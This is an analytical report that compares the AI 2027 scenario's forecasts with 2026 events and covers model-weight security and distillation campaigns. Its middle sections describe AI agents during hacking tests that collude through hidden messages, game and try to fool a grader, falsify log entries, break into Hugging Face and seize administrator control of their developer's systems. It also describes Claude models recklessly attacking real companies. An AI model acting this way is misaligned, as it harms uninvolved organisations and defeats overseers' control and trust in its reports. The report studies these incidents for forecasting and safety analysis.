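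| Searching for flaws in many copies | Thousands of copies of Agent-2 | Thousands of runs across many programs | Yes |
| Restricted release | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal | Selected outside organisations can use it | Partly |
| Surviving and replicating | Agent-2 might manage it | Not shown | No |
| Speeding up AI research | Three times as fast | Less than twice as fast | No |

Carlini and colleagues attribute the hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which is the mechanism AI 2027 described. But in AI 2027 this mechanism already gives Agent-1 its hacking skill by late 2025, so it is not evidence that Agent-2 came early.

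The forecast was closest on parallel searching. Like Agent-2, Mythos Preview was useful largely because many copies could work at once. One difference is that Anthropic's copies worked offline on isolated machines, so they didn't have to work faster than defenders could respond.

OpenBrain tells almost nobody about Agent-2, whereas Anthropic published a long account of Mythos Preview and sold access to partners. Anthropic also planned to make models of this class generally available once it had strong enough safeguards. Restricting access to partners gave defenders time, while OpenBrain's secrecy mainly protects its lead.

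The comparison with the forecast is most often exaggerated on replication. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher. It gained internet access, emailed the researcher, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. That computer was separate from the system that held the model's weights, and Anthropic says the model showed no ability to reach them. In a harder external test, it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, which describes the other parallels as unnerving, agrees that Mythos had not reached Agent-2's level at replication.

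The largest gap is in the research speed-up. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Two months earlier, the median estimate for Opus 4.6 had been twice as productive, according to Anthropic. But faster staff still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress sped up less than twofold. It thought that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

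Anthropic's combined index of test scores showed some sign of acceleration. It rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the run-up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. The company interviewed the staff involved and credited the gains to human research, but said it could not publish the details that would prove this.

A research multiplier below two fits Dean's forecast, which passes about 1.5 in April 2026, but his Cybench forecast was at least eight months too slow. He derived his 2027 hacking dates from research speed. If hacking can advance faster than research, as it seems to have done in early 2026, a superhuman hacker could arrive while the speedup in AI research is still far below what his table requires.

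## The 2026 incidents in which models broke into real systems

Companies test models' hacking abilities on isolated computers so that the models can't harm anyone. But in 2026, models from at least four companies broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In the largest case, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents also took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers, which is close to an event that Dean gave a 1% chance for December 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported that a model copied its own weights.

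### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the model must build a working attack that uses a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with more safeguards.

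OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials for several of its internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of linked computers) in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models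 or datasets on its platform.

### Cheating on a test

Many ExploitGym tasks turned out to be impossible because the specified flaw doesn't allow the required attack. The 198 tasks that no model OpenAI tested had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another. This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove much of the behaviour.

An agent passes a task by submitting a hidden string, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the right string for any task without solving it. They did not submit these strings because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have scored 100% without the attack by submitting the strings they already had.

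OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since many agents were already confident that their task had no solution to find. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. More than 90% of the agents already active in the group when the attack began took part.

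METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its count of 1,200 agents, which comes largely from a simple text search. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI, too little time to read over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to summarise most of the material. METR warned that Sol made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

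OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in, but its own findings make the behaviour look less rare. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. Cheating had increased during the research model's training, which had rewarded it in some cases. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but labs will keep testing models without those protections.

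### Eleven days to notice

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the test and let it continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers the takeover after an outage and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
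| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Agents take control of more of OpenAI's systems, and a new alert leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face stopped the attack about two days after it began. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came 11 days after its agents first accessed the internet. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials they had collected and heard that Hugging Face had already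 done so.

OpenAI told the public a day later, so most of the delay was in detection. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI designed that monitoring knowing what had happened, and the June alert shows that staff can receive a warning and still let a test run.

### The agents inside OpenAI

The agents' attacks on OpenAI's research systems were separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. From 26 June until the outage on 4 July, the agents could run commands on the internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, but agents regained administrator access on 13 July.

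The agents went furthest on 19 July, when they gained the highest level of control over one of the machines running their test environment, and then administrator rights over a cluster. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra.

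The first alert that day came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, the agents obtained the secrets and the cluster access. At 17:34, an agent solved its original hacking task.

Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and shut down six of the agents' workloads. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole cluster, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Only OpenAI has given a public account of these events, because METR agreed to exclude the attacks on OpenAI's own systems from its investigation.

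### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September, after finding test records that its first search had missed.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
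|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used one victim's credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
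| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's web application | Eventually realised the target was real and stopped |

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude therefore didn't have to break out, whereas OpenAI's agents knowingly worked around the limits on their internet access. Anthropic says that in the three incidents it reported in July, Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't copy itself elsewhere or deliberately try to escape.

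Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. By September it had changed its mind, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might be doing harm, but stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

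The open connection explains how Claude reached real companies, and recklessness explains why it kept attacking them. Repairing the test environment would fix only the first problem. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic was also slow to notice the January break-in, which it found about seven months later, in August. The July report covered three organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of them by then, and neither had detected the attacks on its own.

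The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems in tests before release. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed its models entered real companies' systems during tests.

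### Was OpenAI partially subverted?

Dean estimated that an AI that tried to partially subvert its developer's computers in December 2026 would have a 1% chance of success. Partial subversion requires control of enough computing power to run unmonitored work. Dean put the chance of success at less than 1% for an AI that tried full subversion or self-exfiltration.

Dean worded the rest of that definition in two ways. In his summary, a takeover counts if people either don't know about it or can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely. His detailed section includes only the second condition. Whether the OpenAI incident qualifies depends largely on which wording is used.

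The looser wording probably fits the events of 26 June to 5 July. Agents had lasting control of an internal service and ran commands on it for more than a week. Staff knew from the June alert that agents were misusing the service, but they didn't discover the administrator-level takeover until 5 July. On 19 July the agents also started their own workloads and obtained credentials for the intrusion-detection tool.

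OpenAI was still recording what the agents did, so their work wasn't entirely unmonitored, but the records were not fully reliable. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, though OpenAI says that none of the agents' attempts to falsify their actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The falsified entries all looked like small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people.

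The incident does not meet the stricter wording. OpenAI regained control on 5 July by taking one service offline, and on 20 July by deleting accounts and stopping workloads remotely. It later rebuilt the cluster, but companies often do that as a precaution after a break-in, so the rebuild does not show that less drastic steps would have failed.

The stricter wording is the better test because it separates a break-in that staff can clean up from a real loss of control. By that standard, the incident fell just short of partial subversion, and Dean's 1% estimate has not failed. By the looser standard, something he thought very unlikely to succeed in December succeeded about five months earlier.

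His percentage also leaves out the number of attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). OpenAI's agents shared what they learned, so their attempts weren't independent and this calculation doesn't describe the incident. But a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once can't treat a 1% risk from each as small.

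The agents gained administrator rights over a cluster on 19 July, but staff removed them without touching the machines, so the incident was not full subversion either.

### Much less skill than the forecast assumed

In his probabilities, Dean assumes that an AI needs a hacking horizon of about 3,000 hours, or a working year, for an even chance of success. He forecasts a horizon of about two and a half hours for the best model of July 2026, less than a thousandth of that. OpenAI hasn't published a hacking horizon for its research model. Even if the model's horizon was ten times as long as Dean forecast, it would have been less than a hundredth of the 3,000 hours.

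That threshold came from his poll of security specialists, which asked about a data centre at level 4. Dean didn't expect even OpenBrain to reach that level by the end of 2026. The incident suggests that the specialists' threshold was a poor guide to the systems labs were using. It doesn't show that they were wrong about level 4, because OpenAI's research systems were probably easier to attack than the poll's hypothetical data centre.

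The poll also asked about "an AI" and did not say how many copies would work together. METR believes that OpenAI's agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. A measure of what one AI can do on one task would not include the effects of this cooperation.

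OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face with credentials that users had left exposed online. But the attack also took skill, since the agents found several previously unknown flaws.

### What AI 2027 did not foresee

Dean's supplement considers an AI that is superhuman at hacking and has goals its developers didn't intend. The 2026 models had an unintended goal in a narrow sense, since OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks and they tried to cheat. But none of them is known to have had plans beyond its test. In AI 2027, a model that can break out might stay where it is because escaping would endanger its long-term plans. A model that breaks out to get a better score on its current test wouldn't have that reason to stay.

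AI 2027 also predicts that tests will provide the warning, as OpenBrain's tests of Agent-2 do in the scenario. In 2026, models did the damage during tests, because companies gave them hacking tasks, removed some of the models' safeguards and relied on isolation that failed.

The victims also differed from those in the forecast. The supplement estimates only the danger to an AI's own developer, and the cyberattacks in the story are mostly between the United States and China. The 2026 break-ins hit organisations that had no part in the tests, including Hugging Face and the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered. Many outside targets are easier to attack than a leading lab, so a forecast for the developer's own servers can't show how likely such harm is.

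No known incident in 2026 involved self-exfiltration. OpenAI's report lists stolen credentials, private code and datasets. It doesn't mention any copying of model weights, but doesn't explicitly rule it out, and no outside investigator has published a review of what the agents did on 19 July, when they had the most access. The agents had little reason to take the weights, because a copy of the model wouldn't have improved their scores.

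## What has been taken from AI labs by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading AI model. The best-proven theft of AI secrets is still the one by a Google engineer who took files about chips and data centres in 2022 and 2023. The largest known loss came through distillation, in which Chinese companies sent tens of millions of requests to American models and trained their own models on the answers.

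### Weights that got out

Two sets of model weights were leaked in earlier years, both by people who had legitimate copies. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of a model that Mistral had shared for early use. Neither leak involved a break-in or, apparently, a government, and neither model was the best available at the time.

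In 2026 outsiders tried to use models that labs had held back, rather than copy the model files. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had reached Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. Russian-speaking criminals attacked about 30 AI companies in pursuit of an unreleased Claude model but failed to gain access to it. OpenAI's own agents got deeper into a leading lab than any outsider is known to have got, and OpenAI has not reported that they copied any weights.

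The lack of a reported theft is weak evidence that none happened, partly because labs have little legal duty to report one. California requires the largest developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, but only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to KQED. A lab might not have to report that a spy had copied its weights. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face shows the need for better rules on sharing information. The public heard about that attack within days because the victim was another company, which chose to disclose it. If a lab's own weights were stolen, there might be no outside victim to disclose the theft.

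An earlier breach at OpenAI took much longer to become public. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed their work, and copied details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, who learned of it from The New York Times in July 2024.

The lack of public reports is some evidence that no state has stolen a leading model. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a state had already done so, and a 30% chance that such a theft would have become public by December 2026, should lower the 20% to about 15%. The lack of reports shouldn't change anyone's view of *AI 2027* much, since the theft in that scenario happens in February 2027.

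### The Google case and Aschenbrenner's window

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose case Aschenbrenner cited, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said Ding had uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. The verdict therefore strengthens Aschenbrenner's example, though it doesn't show that the Chinese government ordered the theft.

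The case cannot confirm Aschenbrenner's forecast that the labs would leak the key AGI breakthroughs to China by June 2026. Ding took the files before Aschenbrenner wrote the essay, and they mostly described hardware and the software that runs it, not methods for training better models.

A leak would confirm the forecast if a Chinese company or agency got a training method from a lab that had kept it private, whether through a spy, a hacker, a recruit or careless talk, before anyone published it or worked it out independently. The method would also have to prove important. No publicly known case fits that description. But Ding began uploading files in May 2022, and the indictment became public 22 months later. At the same pace, a leak that began in June 2026 would become public in April 2028.

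Recruitment is harder to judge. In 2025 ByteDance put a former senior Google researcher in charge of developing its AI models, and Tencent hired a researcher from OpenAI. Nobody has publicly accused either of taking confidential material, but people who change jobs remember how their former employer worked. American labs also worry about losing secrets to each other. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking confidential files while preparing to join OpenAI.

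A bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's argument is that one of the methods he had in mind spread without any known leak. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and kept the details private. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes as apparently competitive with o1, and published an account of its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek may have had inside information, but it may instead have worked the method out itself, with or without help from OpenAI's public models. Aschenbrenner's leak forecast is therefore unconfirmed, and his assumption that China would depend on leaks now looks too strong.

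### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

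DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced text for teaching another model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

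Anthropic said it had used account data to identify specific DeepSeek researchers, and that the data also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the data, and it favours the chip export controls that the accusations help to justify. Statements from other companies give the accusations some support. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told members of Congress the same month that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". Google reported similar attempts against Gemini but did not identify who was behind them.

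The largest campaign came later. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. The exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, averaging about 640,000 a day.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies of distilling frontier AI models. The table combines Anthropic's counts with the agencies' findings as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports them.

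| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | American models it allegedly used | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Claude, GPT, Gemini | Software engineering, mathematics |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Claude, Gemini | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service, agents |
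| StepFun | No published count | Claude, GPT-5 | Coding, agents |
| Z.AI | No published count | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies said the campaigns had run since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this doesn't mean the government directed them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing. On either reading, companies ran the campaigns to improve their products, whereas the thieves in *AI 2027* work for Chinese intelligence.

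### Washington's response and China's

On 22 April the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In it he accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of deliberate campaigns to distil American models on an industrial scale. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the administration would work with American AI companies against the practice. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign began on the day of the committee vote and continued for more than six weeks.

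American export controls restrict the sale of chips but do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June. The September advisory relied mainly on technical defences. The agencies suggested that AI companies look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, share their findings with one another, and secretly give suspected distillers slightly worse answers. Distillers who don't know about the change will train on the worse answers, but ordinary heavy users whom the company wrongly suspects will also get them and have no way of finding out.

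China rejected the accusations each time. In April a Foreign Ministry spokesman called them "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). After American officials accused Moonshot of using Claude to build its Kimi K3 model, the Commerce Ministry replied that there was no evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry both denied the practice and defended it as widespread. In September the ministry again called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

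The defence is more convincing than the denial, because developers everywhere use distillation and American labs trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. The denial is weaker because Chinese researchers have themselves described training models on American outputs. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. An earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had also trained models on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. These documents are better evidence of the practice than accusations from competitors, though they don't prove that any particular company used fraudulent accounts.

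### How much distillation helped

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the most detailed case that distillation matters a great deal. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek's R1 needed only about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples for the training stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. CNAS concludes that even a third of the total would exceed R1's examples by orders of magnitude.

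A third of the total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's examples, so "orders of magnitude" is an exaggeration. The companies' shares were also very unequal. DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, that is 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's examples. On the same assumption, MiniMax had more than 100 billion. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected, so DeepSeek may have collected much more elsewhere.

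CNAS also argues that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't go to such trouble unless distillation was worthwhile. That is a good reason to think it helps, but it doesn't show that it helps a lot, because the data was cheap. Anthropic charges $15 per million tokens of output from its mid-range Sonnet models, so 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, and the resellers charged a fraction of official prices. A company spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training could justify that for a modest improvement.

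The timing also casts doubt on some of the American claims. SecureWorld's summary of the advisory links DeepSeek's campaign to R1 and the earlier V3, both released by January 2025. Most of the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out after that. They could have improved later versions of R1 and V3, but not the original versions that alarmed Washington.

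The agencies also said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3, because imitating a stronger model's answers is only an early step, after which developers spend a long time filtering data and running reinforcement learning. Anthropic had also switched off access to Fable worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, about five weeks before Moonshot released K3. Moonshot could still have collected Fable's answers and used them late in training, but they would probably have made little difference.

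Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, discusses the February accusations. He says that data from the right model can help a lab catch up much faster in a particular area, but that the likely effects of the three campaigns were "very mixed". Much distillation consists of using a model to clean up data the developer already has.

A proper test of distillation's effect would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that one such training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a decision to concentrate on the skills that customers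 pay for.

Reuters's sources disagreed in the same way. An American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the evidence better, because China's leading companies also have skilled researchers, their own training methods and, by American accounts, smuggled chips.

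### Does distillation make theft unnecessary?

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including any that its owner has hidden from customers. Someone who distills the model gets only its answers to the questions they asked, and a model trained on those answers may be worse than the original even in the areas they cover. Either way, the resulting model may not refuse harmful requests, because a thief can train the refusals away and a distiller may never copy them.

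Distilling a model that is already on sale is usually a better choice than stealing its weights. Distillation needs no spies, and a company that gets caught loses some accounts and risks sanctions, whereas the President in *AI 2027* answers the theft of weights with cyberattacks. Stolen weights are also hard to make money from. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country such as Russia couldn't sell access to a stolen model as cheaply as OpenAI does, because it lacks the chips and the scale. This weakens the case that China would risk a break-in just to keep its commercial products competitive.

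In *AI 2027*, China couldn't distill Agent-2 instead of stealing it, because OpenBrain doesn't sell access to the model. Similarly, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners when Alibaba ran its campaign. Anthropic told the senators that distillation would help China match Mythos Preview, but there is no public evidence that Alibaba had access to it, so Alibaba presumably distilled weaker Claude models.

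Better defences against distillation could therefore make theft more attractive. If labs hide their models' reasoning, block suspicious accounts and keep their best models private, a rival that has relied on cheap distillation will have to fall behind, do more of its own research or find another way to get access. Kratsios expects such rivals to fall behind, arguing that models built on distilled abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

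Some attacks fall between distillation and theft of a model's weights. In October 2026 the security company Xint reported a flaw in how OpenAI's systems shorten long conversations. Townsend (2026) explains in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers could use the flaw to move one model's reasoning into another, which might make distillation cheaper. A rival that did this would get material OpenAI never meant to sell, but not the weights.

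For now, distillation makes the theft of a publicly available model less likely. It is much less relevant to the theft of an unreleased model, as in *AI 2027*, and the motive for that kind of theft will grow if labs keep their strongest models to themselves.

### How secure the labs are

Dean expected the leading American lab to protect its weights at RAND's level 2 in December 2025 and level 3 in December 2026. No leading lab is known to have published an independently certified level. RAND wrote the levels as benchmarks, and no official body checks whether a lab meets them.

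Dean's own standard, a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker, would be very hard to certify. To show with 95% confidence that a lab meets it, testers would have to stage 59 realistic attacks and see every one fail.

Anthropic has described its defences in the most useful detail. In May 2025 it adopted its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of protections for its most capable models. The protections included more than 100 security measures, such as early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Dean had not expected the leading lab to restrict its fast connections until 2026.

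Anthropic designed the standard to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. It did not design it to stop states that specifically target the company, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle weights. If the measures work as intended, they come close to level 3 against outsiders but fall short against insiders. That is slightly better than Dean's forecast for the end of 2025.

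Other labs' security levels are harder to determine. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels in recommending protection for models with particular dangerous abilities, but it doesn't certify what the company has achieved. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could see new algorithms, moved some of its technology onto offline computers and blocked internet connections by default. These changes would help protect secrets as well as weights, and fit Dean's forecast that the leading lab would raise its protection of secrets from level 1 to level 2 during 2025.

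The attacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 are better evidence than any company's description of itself, because they tested real systems. The agents started inside a test environment with few permissions, much like the lone insider a lab at level 3 should be able to stop, but they gained administrator control of an internal service and later of a research cluster.

This is evidence that those research systems had not reached level 3 in July. But OpenAI may have protected the weights of its leading models better, and hundreds of cooperating agents are harder to stop than one employee. OpenAI has since rebuilt the affected systems. The public evidence fits Dean's level 2 for 2025 reasonably well, but it gives little reason to think that every leading lab had reached level 3 by December 2026.

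## How others have graded the forecasts

Several people have scored *AI 2027* against events, including the team that wrote it. The team most recently estimated that AI is progressing at 70–90% of the speed in the story. That figure leaves out Dean's hacking forecasts, one of which came true early, and covers little of the plot about China, the least accurate part of the story. Other graders have relied more on resemblances between the story and the news, which are weaker evidence. The most important test of the 2027 hacking dates came in November 2026, when METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models.

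### The team's own grades

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares 15 numerical predictions with the results. Each prediction gets a pace, which is 100% if reality kept up with the scenario and 50% if it moved half as fast. The team averaged the paces by category and got roughly 65%. It did this because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and it did not want those to dominate. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%.

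The accuracy of individual forecasts varied widely. The story had AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI can complete reliably grew at 1.04 times the pace in one version of the team's forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace in the graph the team originally shared, which contained an error.

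At 65% of the story's speed, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would take about 32 months, so the story's final year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The team also judged most of the text's qualitative claims about 2025 to be on pace. On hacking, they wrote that AI seemed very strong at assisting people, but that it was unclear how good it was alone. That verdict was cautious, since Anthropic had disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which Claude did most of the hands-on work, three months earlier.

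Neither this post nor the team's August update mentions Cybench, the hacking horizon or top-hacker-equivalents. Dean expected Cybench scores to rise from 40% to 100% in the 24 months after December 2024. The best models took 14 to 16 months, at least 1.5 times the forecast pace. Adding this result to the other 15 would raise the simple mean from 75% of the forecast pace to about 80%.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall estimate to 70–90%, depending on the measures included and the averaging method. The update also dropped the expired benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, and this change of method may account for some of the increase.

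They called the story's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. They thought they would probably have heard if China had merged its AI projects and made computing power a priority, as it does in the story. The forecast of a six-month gap between the countries was about right, as the gap was seven months. They also judged that OpenAI and Anthropic did not deserve the SL3 rating that OpenBrain has by then, because neither was secure against AI agents, though their rating might be higher for model weights alone.

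In the story, China's national effort leads to the theft of Agent-2. The missed chapter is therefore stronger evidence against the theft forecast than a late benchmark score, but it can't be measured as a pace, so it doesn't affect the 70–90% figure.

### Grades from outside the team

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written by a reader, was the earliest outside check and among the most favourable. It concluded that the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September or soon after. It credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% on SWE-bench Verified, three points short of the forecast. That score came from picking the best of several parallel attempts, whereas the AI Futures Project's 74.5% did not. A commenter pointed out that even on the generous scores, AI had gained 12 points in six months, a pace one-third slower than the 15 points in five months that the story implied.

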